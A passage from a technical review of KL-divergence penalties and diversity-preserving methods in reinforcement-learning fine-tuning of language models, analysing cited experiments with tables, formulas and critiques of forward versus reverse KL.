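|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Over the last 15 epochs, pass@1 rose by 0.4 points and pass@256 fell by 4.6, a loss of more than 11 points of pass@256 for each point of pass@1 gained. This is the clearest measure of the trade-off in any of these experiments, but it applies only to the late part of one run.

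During those epochs the model kept improving on its training problems, from 69% of attempts correct to 77%, while its accuracy on new problems from the same source stayed near 72%. Over the whole run, the share of training weight on problems that the model solved in seven or eight of its eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%.

The argument rests on how pass@k depends on the chance p of solving a problem in one attempt:

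pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each sample has a 1/8 chance of being correct, pass@256 is already within about one part in 10^15 of 100%. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on its most common solutions, which may be wrong for other problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that most updates in standard RLVR are overtraining when judged by pass@256.

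They overstate how reliably one success shows that a problem is solved. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 7.7% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%. At a true rate of 0.1%, a success in eight attempts is rare, and a problem that gets one still has a pass@256 of only 23%, so reinforcing that success could help considerably.

An intervention by Chen and colleagues supports the broader argument. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered it, and the decline grew with the success rate. They also tracked individual problems during standard training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more went from solvable to failing every attempt, so a falling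 average can hide new abilities.

This account explains the collapse without including a KL penalty in its analysis. A penalty could still help by limiting the drift on problems the model has already solved. If pass@256 keeps falling after accuracy has levelled off, a developer can avoid the later losses by keeping an earlier checkpoint, whatever the value of β.

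## Experiments that change the direction of the divergence

With perfect training, a forward-KL penalty would keep no more variety among equally rewarded answers than a reverse-KL penalty, so any advantage must come from how training works in practice. Several groups have tested replacing reverse KL with forward KL. Their results conflict, partly because most of them also changed something else, such as which prompts the penalty covers or which model wrote the responses it is averaged over.

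### Preference training with six divergences

In 2023 Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO, their version of DPO in which f′(u) replaces ln u, with u again the ratio of policy to reference probability. For each preference pair, training tries to raise the margin

m = β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l),

where u_w belongs to the preferred response and u_l to the rejected one. The model's predicted chance that people choose the first is σ(m).

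Ordinary DPO uses reverse KL, and its margin is β ln(u_w/u_l), where u_w and u_l are the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses divided by the reference model's. Doubling the probability of the preferred response therefore helps as much as halving that of the rejected one. With forward KL the margin is β(1/u_l − 1/u_w). Both ratios start at 1, so raising u_w without limit adds only β to the margin. At β = 0.1 that lifts the predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%, and any further increase has to come from making the rejected response less likely. If u_w stays at 1, a predicted preference of 73% requires the rejected response to become 11 times rarer under forward KL, compared with 22,000 times rarer under reverse KL.

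The second column below gives this number for each divergence, with β = 0.1 and the preferred response unchanged. The other columns show results from Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that Wang and colleagues trained on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. They sampled 25 responses per prompt at temperature 1. Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording, so a lower score means more varied responses. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

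| Divergence | Times rarer | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 22,000 | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 44,000 | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 102 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 36 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 20 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 11 | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

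In experiments by Wang and colleagues, forward KL produced the most varied text and reverse KL gave the best accuracy. They interpret this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity that developers can adjust by choosing a divergence.

The second column suggests a simpler explanation. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon require large changes and gave nearly the same results. The other four require small changes, and their models were more varied and less accurate. A model that has moved less from its starting point would show both effects whatever the direction of the divergence. Forward KL would require a 22,000-fold change only if β were about 0.000045. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and diversity at only one setting per divergence, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the direction from that of the constraint's strength.

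Forward KL's accuracy is also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its extra variety came with very little alignment. Sampling settings affected the variety of wording more than the direction of the divergence did. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increased the reverse-KL model's distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657, although Wang and colleagues did not report the quality of those responses.

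In a separate test on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Jensen–Shannon did best with GPT-4 as the judge. It beat reverse KL and the α-divergence, and the α-divergence slightly beat forward KL. But Jensen–Shannon's outputs were barely more varied than reverse KL's, and at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4 their self-BLEU was slightly worse.

Wang and colleagues also tried the divergences in PPO, using GPT-2 on film reviews. Putting a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty in the reward made training unstable. Their forward-KL term is t ln t, where t = π_ref/π, and their reverse-KL term is −ln t. For a sampled response that is 1,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, the forward-KL term is about 6,900 and the reverse-KL term is about −6.9. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss worked better for every divergence except reverse KL.

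### Changing the fit to a fixed target

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method, f-DPG, which changes a different divergence, the one between the policy and a target distribution. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the developer specifies the target, which can be the reverse-KL target π*, then trains the policy to minimise a chosen f-divergence from it. Unlike f-DPO, f-DPG has to estimate the target's normalising constant.

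f-DPG keeps the target fixed, so it compares D(π‖π*) with D(π*‖π), as the textbook account of mode seeking does. In both methods, Wang and colleagues report the lowest entropy under reverse KL and the highest under forward KL. A perfect fit in f-DPG would give the same policy under every divergence, so a difference in entropy means that at least one policy didn't match the target. The f-DPG result supports the textbook account of imperfect fitting, but it doesn't show what happens when developers swap the penalty, because that also changes the target.

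### Replaying answers to problems the model has mastered

Li and colleagues make the strongest experimental case for forward KL in RLVR. Their method, Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), treats easy and hard prompts differently:

1. Before training, the starting model attempts each prompt eight times. Prompts that it solves at least six times (seven for Qwen models) count as mastered.
2. The model answers each mastered prompt once more. If the answer is correct, the developers store it. If not, they drop the prompt or move it to the hard set.
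3. On hard prompts, the policy trains on the reward with no KL penalty.
4. On mastered prompts, there is no reward. The loss is a divergence between the reference model and the policy, computed on the stored answers.

With forward KL, the loss on a stored answer is −ln π plus a constant, so step 4 is ordinary SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. Li and colleagues call this a rehearsal mechanism. It needs no reference model during training because the answers and their probabilities are already stored.

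The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries on the Bird dataset, using 6,710 hard prompts and 2,248 mastered ones. A program ran each query and checked the result. Li and colleagues tested the models on Bird, on Spider (a second SQL dataset, with different databases), and on six sets of mathematics problems not used in training. Greedy accuracy is measured by always choosing the most likely token. The last column averages pass@k over the mathematics sets, with k between 8 and 64. All figures are percentages.

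| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| DAPO with reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Replay, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| Replay, α = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
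| Replay, α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Replay, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Replay, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the direction of the divergence hardly mattered at 16 samples. Reverse KL scored 71.8% and forward KL 71.6%, with almost equal greedy accuracy. But Li and colleagues report a gap by 256 samples, when GRPO and DAPO had levelled off at about 75%, reverse KL was somewhat higher, and the replay methods were clearly ahead.

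The gaps between forward and reverse KL were large outside the training data. Forward KL scored 5 points higher than reverse KL on Spider. After SQL training, the model kept all of its mathematical ability with forward KL but lost 12 points with reverse KL. The loss also appeared on larger test sets such as OlympiadBench, where pass@16 was 33.8% with reverse KL and 46.1% with forward KL.

Li and colleagues write that on unfamiliar tasks, models trained with reverse KL collapsed even more severely than those trained without a penalty. The mathematics results support this, but on Spider, adding reverse KL to DAPO raised pass@16 from 76.7% to 80.6%.

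Another experiment in the same paper tested variety directly. The starting model was built to write SQL in five styles, and 32 answers per question were sampled after training. With GRPO and reverse KL, most answers had converged on one style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture. If every style is equally accurate, the distribution that exactly optimizes the reverse-KL objective keeps all five in their original proportions, so the collapse happened because training failed to reach that distribution.

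### How much of the gain comes from the replay

The forward- and reverse-KL runs differ in prompts, samples and reward as well as direction. The reverse-KL penalty applied to every prompt, including hard ones where the model needed to change, and used the policy's own samples, whether right or wrong. The forward-KL term applied only to mastered prompts and used only verified answers from the starting model. The forward-KL run also dropped the reward on mastered prompts, where further training has little to gain.

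The "reverse-KL" run may not have had a reverse-KL gradient, because Li and colleagues followed the standard GRPO implementation, which usually puts the k3 estimator in the loss.

The α-divergence runs help separate these effects. They all use replay and the same coefficient of 0.01 as both KL runs, and α = 0.2 is close to reverse KL. On mathematics, the α = 0.2 run scored 57.9%, compared with 48.5% for the ordinary reverse-KL penalty and 61.0% for replay with forward KL. Switching to replay while staying near reverse KL therefore closed three quarters of the gap. On Spider, however, α = 0.2 did no better than the ordinary penalty, and pass@16 rose steadily as α approached 1.

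Even within the replay runs, changing the divergence also changed how hard the loss pulls on a stored answer. If the policy now gives that answer u times as often as the reference model did, the loss raises its log-probability with a strength of

1 for forward KL,

(u^(1−α) − u)/α for an α-divergence,

(u/2) ln[(1 + u)/(2u)] for Jensen–Shannon.

The last two are zero at u = 1, where the policy matches the reference model, and negative above it. Forward KL pushes the stored answer up at every value of u. For an answer that has become 100 times rarer than under the reference model, the strengths are 0.08 at α = 0.2, 0.18 at α = 0.5, 0.49 at α = 0.8 and 1 for forward KL. The strength for Jensen–Shannon is only 0.02, but Li and colleagues gave it a coefficient 20 times as large.

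The steady rise on Spider is consistent with the earlier prediction that forward KL restores lost answers more strongly, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that a stronger penalty of any kind preserves more answers. Raising the Jensen–Shannon coefficient from 0.01 to 0.2 similarly raised pass@16 from 80.8% to 84.1% on Spider and from 68.1% to 72.4% on Bird. Greedy accuracy on Bird also rose, from 59.8% to 62.8%.

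The choice of prompts mattered too. Li and colleagues kept the Jensen–Shannon divergence and varied how many of the eight attempts had to succeed before a prompt counted as mastered:

| Correct attempts required | Mastered prompts | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 87.2 |
| 7 | 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 87.2 |
| 6 (main setting) | 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
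| 5 | 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| All prompts | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

In the last row, every prompt had both the reward and the replay term. Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the untrained model's 75.0%, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO. Li and colleagues blame the stored answers. If the model solved a prompt once in eight attempts, only that one success is stored, and the policy can reduce the loss by copying it. A single lucky answer is a poor representation of the starting model's behaviour.

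The run in the first row reached 73.5% with less than a third as many prompts as the main setting. Li and colleagues stored all eight correct answers per prompt in that run, which may explain part of the result, and they recommend this version. Changing the prompts and stored answers while keeping the divergence fixed moved pass@16 on Bird by 4.2 points, while the forward- and reverse-KL runs had differed by 0.2 points.

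Their theoretical argument isn't specific to forward KL either. They prove a lower bound on how much an update improves the policy, with a bonus that depends on the stored answers being better than the policy's own. The proof uses the divergence only to bound the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Reverse KL bounds that distance in the same way, so the theorem supports replaying good answers.

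For all the SQL figures, Li and colleagues trained each method three times and reported the run with the best pass@16 on Bird, which favours methods whose results vary more between runs.

### When the training task is mathematics

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with mathematics as the training task. This table gives averages over seven test sets, with average single-attempt accuracy first and average pass@k second:

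| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 / 55.1 | 22.3 / 65.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 20.9 / 51.8 | 41.4 / 67.7 |
| Reverse KL | 20.1 / 49.6 | 40.6 / 68.0 |
| Replay, forward KL | 21.3 / 54.4 | 41.4 / 70.4 |
| Replay, Jensen–Shannon | 22.1 / 54.2 | 42.3 / 70.7 |

The 2.4-point advantage of forward over reverse KL on Qwen comes entirely from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each. The forward-KL model solved two more problems on the first and three more on the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences on the other five test sets cancel out.

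The evidence from Llama is better. Forward KL led by 5 points on OlympiadBench and was ahead or level on every other test set. But training barely improved Llama's single-attempt accuracy under any method, so the result mostly shows that replay limits the damage when training isn't working. Li and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, where replay again beat GRPO and DAPO, but that experiment had no reverse-KL run.

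### Swapping the penalty within one recipe

Lee and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and changed only the KL term in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems with β = 0.05, after a short round of SFT to standardise the answer format. The averages over three test sets were:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
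| GRPO, reverse KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO, forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |

Forward KL raised pass@256 by 1.3 points and barely lowered pass@1. The textbook account predicts a gain in this direction, but this one amounts to only about two of the 234 problems in the test sets. Using any penalty at all made a similar difference.

Lee and colleagues averaged over five seeds but listed only one in their training settings, so the reported spread may reflect repeated sampling from one trained model. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which suppresses unlikely answers and could hide some of the extra wrong answers and extra variety that forward KL should leave in the distribution.

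The labels are a problem here too. Lee and colleagues approximate their KL term with k3. If they put this estimate in GRPO's loss, as is usual, the run labeled reverse-KL also had a forward-KL gradient at each token, so the small difference between the two runs is unsurprising.

Yao and colleagues found the opposite ranking with FRPO, their method that also charges each token for later divergence. They tried both directions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and measured pass@16 on six mathematics tests:

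| Test | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.6% | 84.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3% | 32.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 79.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1% | 58.6% |
| MinervaMath | 46.4% | 48.0% |

Reverse KL did better in five of the six comparisons and scored 4.6 points higher on average. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. If so, the extra randomness didn't help the model find solutions, since useful variety would have raised pass@16.

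It is unclear, however, whether the forward-KL runs used a forward-KL penalty. With r = π_ref/π, Yao and colleagues give two formulas for the forward version of k3. The first, r ln r − r + 1, averages to D(π_ref‖π) over the policy's samples. The second, 1/r + ln r − 1, does so only over samples from the reference model, while FRPO trains on samples from the policy. Over those samples, the second formula averages to

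Σ π²/π_ref − 1 − D(π‖π_ref),

which is a chi-squared divergence minus the reverse KL divergence. It penalises the policy for making rare responses common and does little to bring back lost ones.

The result also depends heavily on whether the penalty is corrected for the length of the remaining text. Because k3 is never negative, the penalty on a token grows with that length. Yao and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the average penalty for the remaining length. The reverse-KL average fell from 52.4% to 47.9%, a drop about as large as the original gap between the directions, and the forward-KL average fell from 47.8% to 46.4%. With the correction, forward KL scored 7 points higher than reverse KL on MATH-500. The reported standard deviations come from resampling answers and don't measure how much results would vary across training runs.

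### Which comparisons isolate the direction

| Comparison | What changed along with the divergence | Result with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO | How far the model must move to fit the preferences | More varied, much less accurate |
| DPH-RL against the reverse-KL penalty | Prompts, source of samples, correctness filter and reward | Level on Bird at 16 samples, better on Spider and mathematics |
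| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 against forward KL | Strength of the pull on stored answers | Higher pass@16 at the same greedy accuracy on Bird |
| GRPO with each penalty (Lee and colleagues) | Perhaps little, since both gradients may be forward | Slightly higher pass@256, equal pass@1 |
| FRPO | Perhaps the type of divergence | Lower pass@16 on five of six tests |

None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of the divergence's direction. The α-divergence series in DPH-RL comes closest for a penalty on stored answers, because the prompts, samples and coefficient stay the same. The experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest for the ordinary penalty. Shah and colleagues' comparison of k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss contrasts a true reverse-KL gradient with a forward-KL one on the same kind of samples, but reverse KL did better only on accuracy.

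Using the same β for both directions does not make a comparison fair either, because it can constrain them to different degrees. A better test would run each direction at several values of β and compare pass@k between models with equal pass@1. Lee and colleagues happened to have models with equal pass@1, and forward KL's lead in pass@k was about two problems. Li and colleagues had runs on Bird with nearly equal greedy accuracy, and forward KL had no lead at 16 samples.

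## Getting diversity by other means than the direction

No penalty in the f-divergence family changes the proportions among equally rewarded answers, so a developer who wants different proportions has to change something else. Some researchers give the entropy part of the penalty its own weight or alter the reward for unlikely answers. Others specify the distribution they want and train the policy to match it.

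### Weighting entropy separately

As Jaques and colleagues had noticed in their work on melodies, the reverse-KL penalty combines an entropy bonus, H(π), with a term that favours responses the reference model finds likely. The standard penalty weights both by β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, propose Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which gives entropy its own weight, ω (they write it as α), and maximises

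E[R(y)] + ω H(π) + β E[ln π_ref(y)].

Setting ω = β gives back the standard objective. Otherwise the target is

π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/ω) × e^(R(y)/ω).

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same formula for a KL penalty with an added entropy bonus.

The exponent on the reference probability is new. When ω is twice β, the exponent is 1/2, which reduces the ratio between the correct answers A and B in the running example from 15:1 to 3.9:1. With β = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, the target probabilities are 78.8% for A, 20.4% for B and 0.8% for the wrong answer C. C's probability rises because ω also divides the reward. Keeping ω at 0.1 and lowering β to 0.05 gives the same 3.9:1 ratio but leaves almost no probability on C.

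Flattening the reference model is riskier for long text, because so many possible strings are bad. Suppose the reference model produces gibberish once in a million samples, spread evenly over 10^12 different strings that all earn zero reward. Taking the square root of each string's probability raises their combined weight from one millionth to 1,000. Gibberish would then make up 91% of the target distribution at β = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, and 6% at β = 0.05 and ω = 0.1.

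SPL also has a DPO version, which weights the policy's log-probabilities by ω and the reference model's by β:

−ln σ( ω ln[π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)] − β ln[π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Slocum and colleagues motivate SPL with a result about disagreement. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response y₁ to y₂. A reward model that fits this preference gives y₁ a lead of ln[p/(1 − p)], because σ of that number is p. If the reference model finds the two equally likely, the standard target then makes y₁

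[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

times as likely as y₂. An 80/20 split has odds of 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 the odds become 4^10, or about a million to one, so the policy gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time and the minority's 0.0001%.

The result extends to several options if one reward per option can describe all the preferences. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gives all four options equal probability and β = 0.1, the target distribution would put 99.996% of its probability on a higher minimum wage.

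They blame the KL regulariser for this, but their own formula suggests otherwise. For the 80/20 split:

| β | Majority's choice | Minority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

A larger β brings the minority view back, and removing the penalty eliminates that view. The amplification comes from maximising the reward with too weak a penalty, and the values Slocum and colleagues call typical, from 0.01 to 0.1, are all too weak.

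Their better argument is that the two terms are coupled, so raising β to 1 also ties the policy more tightly to the reference model. If that model gives the majority's choice only 10% of the time, the target at β = 1 gives it 31% of the time, far below the 80% of raters who prefer it. SPL with ω = 1 and β = 0.1 gives it 76% of the time. Matching the raters exactly requires ω = 1 and either an indifferent reference model or β = 0, but setting β to 0 would remove the protection against gibberish.

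### What SPL achieved

Slocum and colleagues call ω/β the global temperature, because the SPL target is the DPO target with the probability of each whole response raised to the power β/ω. Ordinary sampling temperature rescales probabilities one token at a time, which can ruin long text. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, 74% of 300-token responses contain no nonsense. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 1%, the share falls to 5%.

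The chat experiment used Mistral-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on Anthropic's dialogue preferences with β = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. It compared SPL with DPO at higher sampling temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL had the better trade-off in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. When the comparison also included filters that discard unlikely tokens, such as min-p, SPL beat every sampling method in only six pairings. SPL's quality also fell as the global temperature rose, but its text never became mostly nonsense.

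For mathematics they trained a different Mistral model on general preference data and drew 128 solutions per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct solution:

| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
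| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| MATH, easy | 92.8 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 86.1 |

SPL helped only on the hard problems, and the best setting differed between the two datasets. A global temperature of 1.1 gained nearly 10 points on hard GSM8K problems, while 1.2 lost almost 6. With a single attempt, DPO did at least as well as SPL on every set of problems. When both methods used min-p sampling, DPO did better on hard GSM8K and SPL did better on hard MATH, so a developer could get much of the benefit without retraining.

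SPL also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence in an answer and how often that answer is right. On two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the SFT model more overconfident. SPL at higher global temperatures was better calibrated than the SFT model and about as accurate as DPO. These results are weaker evidence for retraining than the chat results, because Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary temperature scaling works well for single-token choices.

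They also collected 32 responses to each of 60 political statements. SPL at a global temperature of 2 took a wider range of positions than DPO. The test measured the spread of opinion but did not check whether the shares matched those of any population, so although the formula implies proportional representation, they have not demonstrated it in a trained model.

### Raising the reward for good but unlikely responses

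GX-Chen and colleagues point out on their project page that, with an entropy bonus, probability still grows exponentially with reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all sufficiently good responses have the same probability in the target distribution.

The developer chooses a threshold for a good response. Within each batch, the anchor z is the good response that the reference model finds likeliest. MARA leaves the rewards below the threshold alone and gives every good response the reward

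R̄(y) = R(z) + β ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference. In the example at β = 0.1, A is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1, while B's rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 15, or 1.27. The reverse-KL target then gives A and B 50% each, and C 0.005%. The change needs two lines of code and no extra model, since the software already computes π_ref(y) for the penalty.

This guarantee applies to the reverse-KL penalty. With a forward-KL penalty, the same bonus in the example gives B 84% and A 11%, because the forward-KL target rises steeply near the highest reward. But GX-Chen and colleagues found in a simulation that MARA spread probability over all the good responses under either penalty.

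When Qwen2.5-3B was trained to pick 1 or 2 at random, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still used the right format.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with a reward model and tested it on creative questions, drawing 10 answers to each. MARA here modifies RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The quality column uses a reward model not used in training, and the last column estimates how many of the 10 answers express distinct ideas.

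| Model | Quality | Wording (EAD) | Meaning (embedding distance) | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did not improve embedding distance. The reverse-KL version had the lowest score of the five, and the forward-KL version equalled GRPO. The standard errors for distinct ideas are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's lead over RLOO could be due to chance. The forward-KL version has the stronger results, although the theory covers it less well.

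MARA equalises probability across good strings, not across the ideas they express, which may be why the diversity measures give conflicting results. If one method of proof has a thousand good phrasings and another has ten, the target distribution gives the first method a hundred times the probability of the second. In a test on language models that write molecules as text, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59.

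A more serious problem arises when a checker reads only the final answer, because nonsense followed by the right number then counts as good. There are vastly more such strings than sensible solutions, so most of the exact target would be nonsense. Training starts from a fluent model and may never reach those strings. But the bonus still favors unlikely responses. For a correct response 100 nats less likely than the anchor, it adds 0.1 at β = 0.001 and 10 at β = 0.1.

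### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, because each gradient step favours answers that are already common, even when rare ones earn the same reward.

In the running example without a penalty, following the gradient exactly makes A about 200 times as likely as B by the time accuracy reaches 99%, and about 645 times as likely by 99.9%. The paper describes this growth as exponential, but with pass/fail rewards the gradient shrinks as wrong answers disappear, so the growth slows. The paper's claim that collapse is unavoidable holds for the unpenalised objective, but not for the exact optimum under a reverse-KL penalty.

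The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides an answer's reward by the policy's probability of giving it. The average over the policy's samples then becomes

Σ π(o) × [r(o)/π(o)] × ∇ln π(o) = Σ r(o) ∇ln π(o),

where o is an outcome, such as a final answer. The probability cancels, and training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The right-hand side is also the gradient of a forward-KL fit to that distribution, so the method does use forward KL, but to fit a target and not as a penalty.

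The GRPO version estimates an answer's probability from its frequency in the group. If 16 samples contain five As, one B and ten Cs, each A gets a reward of 16/5 = 3.2 and the B gets 16, so A and B each receive 16 in total. A floor on the estimated frequency keeps rare answers from getting extreme rewards.

The paper tests this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid answers are all known. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that each trained model produced, averaged over five seeds. FlowRL is an earlier method that aims to sample in proportion to reward, using a learned normalising constant. All three methods used a KL penalty against the pretrained model.

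| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical rules that fit observations | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are the largest gains in coverage that any of these methods achieved, and they come from direct counts of different valid answers. But on causal graphs, the score ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the floor. The best result used groups of 16 and a floor of 0.2, which would cut the reward for the lone B above from 16 to 5, correcting only part of the imbalance.

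The gain on molecules is harder to judge because results for the standard algorithm, REINVENT, differ widely between experiments. At the stricter of two thresholds, inverse scaling found 1,580 unique high-scoring molecules, compared with 418 for REINVENT. But in the experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues on the same task, REINVENT found 1,614.

Inverse scaling can only work where outcomes repeat. If sixteen stories are all different, each has a frequency of 1/16, so dividing by frequency multiplies every reward by 16, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that. If the outcome is the final answer, inverse scaling also can't diversify solutions to a mathematics problem with one right answer. In the paper's grid experiment, the policy kept both destinations but still collapsed onto a few of the paths to each.

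Training a policy to give each answer with probability proportional to its reward can also lower quality. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones have rewards of 0.1 each, a policy that matches this target gives the best answer only 9% of the time.

### Filtering out wrong answers and keeping the proportions

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) choose a more conservative target in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They take the reference model's distribution, remove every wrong answer and rescale the rest. CoKL has the same target, which gives A 93.75% and B 6.25% in the example.

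They fit the policy to this target, which they call p, with an α-divergence. Their α runs the opposite way from the one used for f-DPO, with forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. Each sampled response earns

[p(y)/π(y)]^(1−α) − 1,

which they clip at 10. Wrong answers earn −1 at every α below 1. If the policy gives B only 0.1% of the time, p/π is 62.5. At α = 0, B would earn 61.5 before clipping, a strong push back towards its proper share. At α = 0.999 it earns 0.004, about the same as A. That end of the range is therefore close to ordinary reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward and no penalty.

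Computing p(y) requires the reference model's success rate on each problem, which is estimated from the samples already drawn for training. If the samples came from the reference model instead, the forward-KL version would reduce to SFT on that model's correct answers. DPH-RL does this with stored answers to easy prompts.

They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They then tested it on 200 other theorems, with 256 attempts at each. The model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty did much better than the original model on the first attempt, but the original had overtaken it by 16 attempts. On one theorem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO-trained model were identical.

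At α = 0.25, the filtering method had the highest pass@256 of the methods tested, and its pass@1 was still considerably higher than the untrained model's. At α of 0.995 and above, its pass@1 matched that of the reinforcement learning methods, and its pass@256 was usually higher than theirs. So changing the divergence gave a fairly smooth trade-off between accuracy on one attempt and coverage over many.

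Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that diversity loss comes from the divergence used for fitting, not from the target. With pass/fail rewards, the mathematics supports their claim about the target. Their case against reverse KL is weaker, because GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) also preserved coverage. In that run and with filtering at α = 0.25, only three theorems went from solved to unsolved. The runs that lost the most coverage had no KL penalty.

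They also can't tell whether a low α helps by changing the path of training or the best fit the network can represent. They suggest raising α gradually during training to find out. The method is unstable at low α without clipping. They tested it on one model and one kind of task.

### Matching a distribution within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which builds its target from a group of sampled responses without using the reference model's proportions. Each response's target share of the group is proportional to e^(r/α), where α is now a temperature. DMPO adds the average squared difference between these shares and the policy's shares to the GRPO loss.

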